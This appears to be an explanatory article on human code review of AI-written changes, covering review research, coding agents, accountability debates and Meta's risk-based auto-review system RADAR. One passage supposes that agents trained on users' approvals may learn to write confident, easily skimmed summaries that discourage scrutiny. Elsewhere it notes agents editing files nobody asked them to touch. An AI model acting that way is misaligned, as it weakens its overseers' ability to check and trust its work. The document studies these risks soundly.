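# Human review of AI-written code and the tools that support it

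## What code review is and how AI changed it

In code review, someone other than the person who proposed a change to a program examines the change before it takes effect. Code review began in the 1970s as a formal meeting. Today it is a routine step in most software work, and people do it mainly by exchanging written comments in web tools.

A codebase is the set of files that make up a program, including its tests and settings. A change is a set of proposed edits to the codebase that colleagues review as a unit. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub call it a pull request, and Meta's developers call it a diff. Merging a change makes it part of the shared codebase.

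### One small change, from proposal to merge

A hypothetical subscription service locks customers out on the last day they have paid for, because one line of code checks whether today is before the end date when it should also allow the end date itself. This is a fault (commonly called a bug), a mistake in code that makes it behave wrongly. A developer corrects the line and adds a test for a subscription that ends today, changing about twenty lines in all. That is an ordinary size for a change. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed some 9 million changes that Google's developers made between 2014 and 2016, and found that the median change modified 24 lines.

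The author writes a short description of what the change does and why, compares the old and new lines side by side, and sends the change to a reviewer. Automated checks run at about the same time. The build turns the source code into a working program and fails if the pieces do not fit together. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis examines the code without running it and warns of patterns that often cause problems. At Google, some of these checks block a change if they fail, unless the developer explicitly overrides them.

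The reviewer reads the edits and attaches comments to particular lines. In one comment, the reviewer asks for a clearer variable name. In another, the reviewer asks which time zone "today" refers to, since a customer in Auckland reaches the end date many hours before a server in Virginia does. The author renames the variable, fixes the time zone and uploads a new version, which the reviewer approves, and the change merges. Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 80% of Google's changes needed at most one round of comments, that fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer, and that the median change went through the whole process in under four hours.

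If nobody had raised the time zone, the customer in Auckland would have encountered an escaped fault, which is one that passes every check and merges. The detection rate is the share of faults in the code that a reviewer or tool finds. It is hard to measure in live code because nobody knows how many faults were there to begin with, so researchers must either plant faults themselves or wait for the missed ones to surface.

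### From the inspection meeting to the comment thread

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, turned code reading into a formal procedure. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, assigned four roles: the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. An inspection had five steps: the team heard an overview, each member studied the material alone, the group met to inspect it, the author fixed the errors, and the moderator checked the fixes. In the meeting, one person paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error and moved on without discussing solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions lasted at most two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

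For systems programming, one inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours from overview to final check. Fagan argued that the time was justified because an error repaired late in a project cost 10 to 100 times as much as one repaired early. Fagan later traced the idea to a first career in hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts and starting the run again. At the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections of a single program of about 4,400 statements found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of testing and six months of use. That count leaves out any error that nobody had noticed by then.

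Few organisations could sustain such formal inspections, though NASA still issues guidance on them. Open-source projects reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s, when dedicated tools such as Gerrit, Microsoft's CodeFlow, Facebook's Phabricator and GitHub's pull requests began to appear. Reviews no longer required a meeting, so author and reviewer could work at different hours. By late 2016, Google's developers were spending an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. Modern review inherited the reputation of Fagan's inspections but takes far less labour, so a figure like Aetna's 82% does not necessarily apply to it.

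### What review is for, and what reviewers find

Fagan's inspections were meant to find errors, but the lighter practice has several purposes. The standard account of these purposes is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Of the programmers, 44% chose finding faults as their main motive, and 39% chose improving the code in ways that don't affect its correctness.

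Fewer programmers put the social purposes first, but nearly everyone interviewed mentioned the spread of knowledge. In the subscription example, the reviewer learns where the program decides who may log in, so someone still knows that part of the code if the author leaves. The rest of the team can see that the rule has changed, which Bacchelli and Bird call team awareness.

The comments did not match the motives. Code improvements made up 29% of the comments and faults only 14%. Most of the faults were small logic errors, such as an overlooked corner case, and only six comments in the sample concerned a high-level fault.

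*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) had already found much the same imbalance by classifying what reviewers discovered in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. It separated functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or modify. Functional defects correspond to faults as defined above, and evolvability defects are more commonly called maintainability problems. After false alarms were removed, maintainability problems made up 77% of the findings in the industrial reviews and 85% in the student reviews. The researchers counted doubtful cases as functional unless the author could settle them, so those cases do not explain the gap. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made to code under review in two projects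 and again found a ratio of about 75 to 25 between maintainability and functional changes.

This is partly because the programmers in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings had tested their code before review, so many functional faults were already gone. Tests don't catch problems like misleading variable names, so those all reach the reviewer.

The other part is that finding faults is difficult. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said it takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Anyone can see that a name is unclear, but to ask about the time zone, a reviewer has to know where the servers run and what the company promised its customers. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees complained about colleagues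 who comment on formatting because it is easy and miss the real mistakes.

Maintainability findings are substantive. Only about a tenth of those that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded concerned layout, and in the industrial reviews more than half concerned structure, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong place. They cite an experiment with two versions of a system that did the same job. Developers took 28% longer to add features to the poorly structured version and 36% longer to fix errors in it. Google deliberately made maintainability a priority. The early employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to force developers to write code others could understand, and Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review tool, still gives readability and maintainability as the main goal.

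*What Is Code Review For?*, an essay on the blog Glyph, goes further and argues that teams should rely on tests, security scanners and similar tools to catch bugs, rather than on review. It says review should introduce colleagues to the team's ways of working and show where a new automatic check is needed. The 75 to 25 split can't settle whether teams should use review to catch bugs, because it measures what reviewers comment on, not what proportion of bugs they find. A reviewer who comments mostly on names and structure may have found nearly all the bugs that the tests missed, or almost none.

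### What the reviewer sees besides the code

In 2026, a reviewer usually sees other information alongside the edits, such as a change summary, test results and static analysis warnings. A change summary briefly describes what the change does, and an AI system can write it from the edits. Test results show which automated tests passed and which failed, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Static analysis warnings mark lines that match a known bad pattern. Developers at Google can label a warning "Not useful", and the company fixes or disables analysers that receive many such labels.

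An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects a change. Its comments appear beside particular lines, as a colleague's would. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) lists CodeRabbit and Sourcery among the AI reviewers on GitHub. It also describes what it calls closed-loop review, in which one AI system contributes the code and another reviews it, with or without a person watching.

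A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm once merged. According to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), Meta uses such estimates to let some low- and medium-risk changes merge after automated review and to send riskier ones to people. A migration report accompanies a bulk conversion of code, such as from one programming language to another. It lists what the tool converted, what passed its checks, and what failed or was left out.

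Several of these aids mark changes, or parts of changes, as needing a person's attention. These are called flagged exceptions. In review by exception, people examine only the flagged exceptions, and everything else merges if it passes automated checks.

Tools that direct a reviewer's attention can also misdirect it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or overlook what it leaves out, instead of checking. For example, a reviewer might approve a change because the summary sounds right, or study the three lines with warnings and skim the other forty. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks, as developers with a review queue usually are.

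### What coding agents altered

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and tests code over many steps with little direction. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which a language model calls tools to read and write files, execute commands and run tests, then checks the results and tries again until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. Developers have adopted agents quickly. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

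Someone could now give an agent the locked-out customer's complaint and get back the corrected line, the new test and a fluent description within minutes. The change would look the same on the reviewer's screen as it did when a person wrote it.

An author who submits AI-written code may never have read it. Until recently, authors knew their code because they had typed it, and reviewers could ask them why a line was there. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. When asked what had changed since AI-assisted authoring, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said they met them less often. One interviewee said the typical answer was "AI just did this and I left it like that."

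Written descriptions, however, seem to have improved. 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking the needed context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. AI systems probably now write many of the descriptions too, though the survey did not test this. If so, reviewers are getting better descriptions from authors who know less about the change. These are developers' impressions at a single company, but they fit the research that *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises. In that research, many agent-written changes on public sites received no human review, and the people involved often spent their effort guiding the agent and did little independent inspection of its code.

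Reviewers have also lost the shortcut of reading a trusted colleague's work lightly and a newcomer's closely. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, since nobody can tell how much of it the named author thought through. The change also doesn't record everything the agent did while producing it, such as commands it ran or private files it opened. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

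AI also changed how long writing code takes relative to reviewing it. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, a coding task took between 10 and 150 hours, and most review meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Even with several reviewers reading in advance, reviewing took less time than writing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that human labour once limited the speed of both, and that agents have removed the limit only from writing. The paper infers this from how the tools work and does not measure it, but the inference is hard to fault wherever a person must still understand the code before approving it. Writing a change no longer takes longer than reading it, so review becomes the bottleneck as the volume of changes grows.

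Newman and colleagues cite some organisations that require human review of every change and at least one that forbids it. This disagreement leaves open whether the human reviewer should read everything, read only what the tools flag, or stop reading code.

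## The case for a person reading every change

The most demanding of the three answers is that a person should read every change before it merges, even if it passes every automated check. Supporters argue that someone must be answerable for what merges, that reviewers know requirements nobody has written down, that people and models make different mistakes, and that a team which stops reading its code eventually can't step in when something goes wrong. These arguments don't depend on reviewers catching most faults. All four support keeping people involved in review, but some support reading every change much better than others.

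### Someone has to answer for the code

A company can discipline a developer, and colleagues can ask a developer to defend a decision, but neither works on a model. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, therefore tells organisations to name a human owner for every AI-generated change and to have a developer approve it before it merges. It says the developer should approve a change only after reviewing and understanding it, and that an AI reviewer's approval does not count. OWASP also wants a record of who approved which change and which model produced it.

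OWASP tells developers to review every file in an agent's change individually and not to approve the change based on its description. Agents often edit files that nobody asked them to touch, such as build settings or unrelated tests, and a reviewer focused on the requested edit overlooks the rest. OWASP calls this the most common way review fails with coding agents, though it gives no figures.

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, chose a looser rule. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals, from a ban on AI contributions to permission with conditions. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) record 425 votes. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other proposal head to head, with a margin of 203 to 148 over its closest rival. The ban needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" but lost to that option by 257 to 144.

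The winning text of Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI. Debian expects contributors to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before they submit it, and holds them accountable for its quality and legal acceptability. It encourages them to disclose AI use but does not require it.

Newman and colleagues cite both Debian and OWASP as requiring human review of every change, but this overstates Debian's rule. Debian's resolution requires the person who submits the work to review it, but does not require a second reader. OWASP goes further and tells organisations not to let AI-generated code bypass their ordinary code review.

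Whether a developer's reading of their own agent's output counts as review matters for a large share of agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed public activity on GitHub in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. A developer who reads an agent's output carefully has done what Debian asks, but someone who thinks of review as an independent check would say that nobody has reviewed the change yet. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes get either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on which definition is used.

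### Approval without scrutiny

The need for someone to blame or sue after a failure does not by itself show that anyone must read the code. Under OWASP's guidance, the developer who approved the code is accountable for it, even if they never opened the files. A company could just as easily name an owner for a system that merges changes nobody has read.

Accountability can also make people careful beforehand, and this effect does depend on a person reading the code. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) expected colleagues to review their code, which motivated them to meet their colleagues' standards. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared review by colleagues with review by a language model. Engineers felt answerable to the team as well as to themselves when colleagues reviewed their code. They still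 felt responsible for the code when the model reviewed it, but only to their own professional standards. Newman and colleagues report that another 2025 study, by Alami, Jensen and Ernst, found that AI review tools weaken a team's collective accountability, partly because a tool cannot reciprocate as a colleague does.

These studies describe how engineers feel about review but don't measure how many faults that feeling prevents. The feeling presumably fades once authors suspect that nobody is reading their changes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" changes, and another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 47% said it is now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they would like, and 19% said it is less common.

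Knowing that someone will read every change can even make authors less careful. An interviewee who had tried to coach an author's agent through review comments described "zero responsibility on the authors". Another said that people submit whatever the agent produces and expect others to be "the checks and balances".

A team that wants reviewers to scrutinize changes has to ask them for something harder to fake than a signature. One of the losing Debian proposals would have required submitters to be able to "explain and defend" their work. A team could require the same of reviewers, and someone who had only clicked "approve" probably couldn't do it.

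### Requirements nobody wrote down

In the subscription example, the reviewer's question about time zones drew on knowledge that was not in the code, and an agent that has only the code may have no way to get it. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI systems miss this kind of context most often in old codebases, which mix current and obsolete patterns, and in very large ones. One interviewee worked in repositories of 22,000 to 25,000 projects. AI reviewers have the same weakness. In a survey, 32% of respondents said that missing project knowledge led to incorrect AI comments about half the time or more.

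Another interviewee described an AI-assisted change to a mail product that fixed the reported problem but broke the way people view mail "like 99% of the time". The example shows why product knowledge matters, but the team noticed the damage only after merging the change. Requiring a person to read every change does not guarantee that the reader knows the product well enough to catch such a mistake.

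Limits on response time, privacy constraints and accessibility requirements often exist only in a few people's heads, and those people gradually forget them. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons behind a system "intent debt". Storey recommends recording them when the team makes the decision, because recovering them later can be impossible. Forty percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents had documented such knowledge or seen others do it. However, one interviewee said that agents sometimes treat a recorded decision as stricter than anyone intended.

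Documentation should weaken this premise over time, but probably won't make it worthless, because people often don't realise they have a requirement until they see code that violates it. However, a reader who doesn't know the relevant part of the product adds little.

Review is also more about what a change is for than how each line works. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. A reviewer can ask about intent without tracing every branch. One interviewee regularly asks authors whether they meant to include an extra feature that the model added, and they often say no.

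### Different mistakes

A reviewer who catches fewer faults than automated checks do is still useful if they catch some that the checks miss. Suppose the checks catch 80 of 100 faults and a person reading the same code alone would catch 50. If the person's chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on whether the checks caught it, the person will find about 10 of the remaining 20. If the person mostly notices obvious faults, which the checks have already caught, they may find none.

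A human reviewer is likely to provide some independent check on AI-written code. OWASP warns that passing tests give no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, since a misreading of the task can affect both. Newman and colleagues cite research in which comments from human and AI reviewers complemented each other.

A model's mistakes are also harder to catch because they are unfamiliar. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a reviewer can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, but a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees checks every conditional in human-written code to make sure the logic is right. Another interviewee also has to ask whether an AI-written change should exist at all. In the survey, 40% said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they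 see it less often. How strongly this supports having a person read every change depends on what share of faults human reviewers catch and which faults AI reviewers miss.

### Losing the ability to step in

Storey begins with a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey met with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together.

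Storey calls this cognitive debt, the erosion over time of a team's shared understanding of its own system. Someone who writes code by hand, even badly, builds at least a partial picture of how it works, but may not if they accept the same code from a model. The loss is hard to notice because the program still runs. It appears later, when developers become reluctant to modify the system or a change has effects that its author did not expect. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other practitioner sources, also reports that working code and passing tests hide the loss of understanding until maintenance and debugging become harder.

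That evidence consists of anecdotes and practitioners' own accounts. Experiments have tested a narrower claim, that people understand code less well when AI helped them write it. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 people (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) two programming tasks each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. The tasks, such as building a gift-list program or adding features to the game Snake, had a limit of 75 minutes each. After each task, participants wrote answers to technical questions that a language model had generated about the code they had just produced.

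With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. That is a modest loss for a large gain in output, but the programs were small and the questions came immediately, which made them easier to answer.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise concludes that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding.

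The AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar library. According to Osmani's *comprehension debt*, those who used AI took about as long as the others but scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill a team needs most when it has to intervene.

The case for universal review depends on whether reading other people's changes restores the understanding that generating code fails to build. Neither Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment nor Anthropic's tested this, because both tested the people who produced the code. Developers disagree about it. Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 43% said that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, and 38% disagreed. One interviewee hesitated to automate reviews because they were "my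 main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

Storey's recommended remedies include human code review, pair programming, and sessions in which developers explain code they did not write. But Storey's standard is that the team together understands the system well enough to change it safely, and no individual has to understand all of it. A team might meet that standard by reading some of the merged changes and holding a weekly walkthrough.

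*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who can't follow the code when a fault appears, so they hand it back to the agent and rerun the tests. This works as long as the agent can find the fault. Supporters of reading every change argue that when it can't, the team needs its own understanding of the code, which nobody can acquire in the middle of an outage.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

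Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about the irony of automation, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

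In their account, an agent produces plans, actions and code faster than its user can examine them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The user starts approving out of habit and relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so loses the expertise needed to spot mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, and the agents may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage a closer look.

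*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) is a position paper that draws on studies from other fields and reports no experiment of its own. Part of its evidence is a study of brain activity during essay writing, which it reports had 54 participants, of whom 18 remained for the last session. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen.

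Mitchell and colleagues' argument supports part of the case for having a person read every change. They want skilled people to keep control of agents because some of an agent's mistakes are irreversible and no test suite can cover everything it might do. But they also hold that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs, which include finished code changes.

Their remedies fit poorly with a rule that someone must read everything. They want organisations to save scarce expert attention for decisions that need judgement and leave the rest to automated checks. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer is really checking it or just signing off.

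On balance, the paper undermines the case for reading every change as most organisations would practise it. If people had to approve more changes than they could absorb, they would start approving out of habit, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. The paper's case is weaker against a team that keeps the volume low and still writes some of its own code. Most of the evidence concerns people who delegated work or approved actions passively, and Mitchell and colleagues do not separate this from slow, critical reading, which may well preserve skill.

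### Generating less

Defenders of reading every change argue that a team controls how much its agents produce. If ten developers can carefully read 60 changes a week, their agents should propose about 60, even if they could propose 200. This is their reply to the standard objection that reading everything can't scale because agents produce changes faster than people can understand them. htmx's *code is cheap*, an essay by a developer, argues that AI has made code easier to produce, but the flood of generated code has made it harder to understand. On this view, if the agents did propose all 200, the team would still have to do the work of understanding the other 140.

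Some teams already apply limits. Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 18% had used or seen rules that block changes above a certain size or complexity. Such rules make each change easier to read, but they don't reduce the total amount of code, because an agent can split one large change into ten small ones. Requiring authors to review their own changes first slows production more, because every change then takes some of its author's time. Of the respondents, 41% had used or seen that practice, and 27% ranked it among the two most helpful, more than any other non-AI measure concerning workflow or organisation. Debian's resolution expects contributors to seek agreement before they submit large-scale automated changes.

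Supporters of Debian's failed ban made the strongest version of the argument. They said the project does not exist to generate as much code as possible for "a shrinking number of human volunteers" to review, and that newcomers who depend on AI never learn enough to replace the reviewers who burn out. Another losing proposal would have let contributors use AI for research and criticism but not submit its output, on the grounds that people who generate material shift the work of checking it onto others. Debian's voters preferred the winning text to that proposal by 251 to 139.

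Limiting how much code agents generate answers the objection about scale, but it gives up much of what agents offer. Martin-Lopez and colleagues' participants got more than twice as far with AI, and a team that merges only what it can read will lose some of that gain. A volunteer project whose users value stability may accept that loss. It is harder to accept at a company where developers may be judged in performance reviews on whether they merge three changes a week, as one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees reported.

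The harm from a missed fault also varies within a single company. A fault in the code that charges customers may do far more harm than a month's delay, while one in an internal dashboard may do almost none. A company that limits how much code AI writes for its payment system but not for its dashboards has already begun to sort changes by risk.

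## The case for sending people only the risky changes

Review by exception extends that sorting to every change, with automated checks clearing the routine ones and people reading the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers don't have enough attention for every change and that a small share of changes causes most of the harm. On this view, time spent reviewing a renamed variable would be better spent on a change to the login system. The argument works only if a tool can identify the dangerous changes before people review them.

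### Scarce attention, concentrated harm

Reviewers report being short of attention. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier. Those who used AI to help them review found it, if anything, slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. Only 25% used AI to rank the parts of a change by how much attention they deserved, and only 13% used it to rank whole changes.

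*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure on reviewers, using company records. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose 51% and the changes people merged more than doubled in size, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

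*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company where developers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, and a small fraction cause severe incidents. That rarity alone doesn't help reviewers choose what to read, because if every change were equally likely to cause an incident, they could catch more incidents only by reading more changes.

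Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, used Meta's records to test whether severe incidents are predictable. These include incidents that disrupt a product's core function with no workaround or that affect privacy, security or billing. Holding back a random 10% of changes would stop about 10% of these incidents. The 10% of changes that a simple statistical model ranked riskiest had caused 27.9% of them, and the riskiest half had caused 84.6%. Incidents are concentrated enough to make sorting changes by risk worthwhile, but nearly three-quarters came from outside the riskiest tenth.

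### From code freezes to a risk score

Meta developed its risk score to decide which changes could merge during periods such as Black Friday, when more people use its products and fewer engineers are available to fix them. The company used to freeze code at such times. Experts later drew up a list of sensitive files, and Meta froze only the changes that touched them. The list needed constant upkeep, and it held back even changes that only edited comments, which can't break anything.

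Instead of the list, the statistical model used about a dozen facts about each change, including how many files it modified, how well the author knew them, and whether earlier changes to them had caused incidents. Like the list, it didn't analyze the code itself, so it could still flag a harmless edit to a code comment.

The newer version is a language model that does read the code. As Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, engineers train the model on past changes, each labeled 1 if it caused an incident and 0 if it did not. The model then predicts the label for a new change, and the probability it assigns to "1" is the risk score. In Abreu and colleagues' tests, the best such model caught about 42% of severe incidents when it flagged 10% of changes, 1.52 times as many as the statistical model caught when flagging the same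 share. When each flagged half of all changes, the language model caught about 89%, only 1.05 times as many as the statistical model.

According to Meta (2025), the risk score let developers merge more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal effect on production. By then, the company had 19 uses for its risk tools.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports on a similar model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, which needs to decide what changes can go out during live events. On data from 2024, 92.6% of the changes the model flagged were risky. It flagged 78.8% of the risky changes, so about a fifth would have gone through. Giving the model the number of lines added and deleted made its predictions worse, which counts against using size as a shortcut for risk. The subscription fix, for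 example, alters a single comparison, which determines who can log in.

A company can also sort changes without a history of incidents to learn from. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that reads each change with its title and description, then labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure always go to a person. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features still switched off can merge without human review. These categories mostly reflect how much damage a fault could do, whereas Meta's score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident.

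### How a change passes through RADAR

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses the risk score year-round to let some changes skip human review. It first sorts changes by whether they came from a person or a codemod, a script that makes an edit across many files. Deterministic codemods follow fixed rules, so Meta can check the script once and trust its output, but AI codemods use a language model, so each edit may come out differently.

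RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance, follows prewritten instructions called runbooks. A runbook might be for removing unused code or moving programs to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

RADAR next checks eligibility, excluding open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting rules, and anything that requires an additional review. To qualify, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts (merged changes that someone later undid), few rejections by people, and a minimum number of merged changes over the previous 60 days. Meta also permanently bars some runbooks because they caused incidents or touch sensitive areas.

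RADAR requires human authors to have a suitable job or a recent history of contributing code, and to belong to an on-call rota. Someone is therefore answerable for the change, even though a second person doesn't have to read it.

The change's risk score must then be within the threshold for its source. The default thresholds below are shares of all changes, ranked from safest to riskiest.

| Source | What Meta vets | Risk score must be in the | AI review of each change | Daily cap |
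|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The script, once | No threshold | No | None |
| AI codemod | Its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| RACER runbook | 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for approved runbooks with strong records | Yes | 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook |
| Person | Role, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes | None |

Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds. One group relaxed its threshold for automated sources so much that the score effectively stopped filtering their changes, and the group relied on the AI reviewer instead.

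The AI reviewer classifies each edit as safe or risky. Removing dead code, adding logging and reformatting are safe. Possible bugs, security holes and large structural edits are risky, and a change with any of these goes to a person. The AI reviewer must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 to approve a change.

Automated validation then applies fixed rules. For example, the build and test results for a human-written change must be in an allowed state.

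An automated change that passes every check merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still wait for a human reviewer.

RADAR's thresholds are ten times looser for a proven runbook than for a person, but developers seem more inclined to trust changes written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether, once various changes had passed automated checks, they would accept them without asking for more explanation. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% would accept a human-written change and 73.6% an AI-written one. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. Reviewers with more experience were no less wary of AI-written changes.

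The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RADAR's loose threshold applies to a narrow, repetitive task with a known record, while the survey asked about AI-written changes in general. When a developer at Meta submits an agent's work under their own name, it presumably takes the stricter human route. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistance blurs the boundary between the categories.

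Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, proposed having a person do the sorting. In their process, a language model reviews every change, the code's author works through its suggestions, and a named "Review Responsible" decides whether a colleague should also read the code. A person can notice that a change is unusual in a way no rule anticipated. But someone has to consider every change at least briefly, so this saves less attention than RADAR.

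### What Meta's results measure

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At its peak, it reviewed about 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that its changes were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

These ratios don't measure how well RADAR reviews code, because Meta selected the changes for low risk. Abreu and colleagues' figures show how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. When their best model ranked past changes by risk, the safer half had caused about 11% of severe incidents, roughly one-eighth as many as the riskier half, even though both halves had gone through Meta's ordinary human review. RADAR's selection is much stricter, since it also excludes sensitive code and favours sources with clean records. Its ratios could therefore look excellent even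 if human reviewers would have caught more faults in the same changes.

To compare the two kinds of review, Meta would have to assign similar low-risk changes at random to RADAR or to a person, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge they did not do. They add that counts of incidents and reverts miss some harm, since developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. These counts also don't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain, the kind of problem reviewers find most often.

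RADAR's revert and incident rates both count all the changes it reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. A change that never merged cannot be reverted, so counting these changes can make the revert rate look lower than it is. The least favourable assumptions for RADAR are that none of the 204,000 merged by another route and that the comparison group contains only merged changes. Even then, its revert rate per merged change was still only a little over half the rate elsewhere, and its incident rate was about one thirty-first.

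Meta's experts also examined every incident and, judging by a footnote, appear to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgement is relevant evidence, but they knew the outcome and worked for Meta, which built the system.

The results do support the more limited claim that Meta can find hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause incidents when merged without prior human review. Finding such changes is a large part of what review by exception requires.

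The evidence for loosening the threshold is weaker. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable. But their ratios cover all 535,000 changes together, so they could hide a rise in faults after the switch. Other rules may also have changed at about the same time.

They also claim that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They give no times in hours that would show what they meant. Houck reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. If they instead meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction would be about 77%.

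Meta (2022) can't supply the missing baseline because it covers a different measure and an earlier period. It reported that in early 2021 the median change spent only a few hours in review, and that the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Adams and colleagues separately report that the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR. Some of either difference may also come from selection, because people tend to approve simple changes quickly too.

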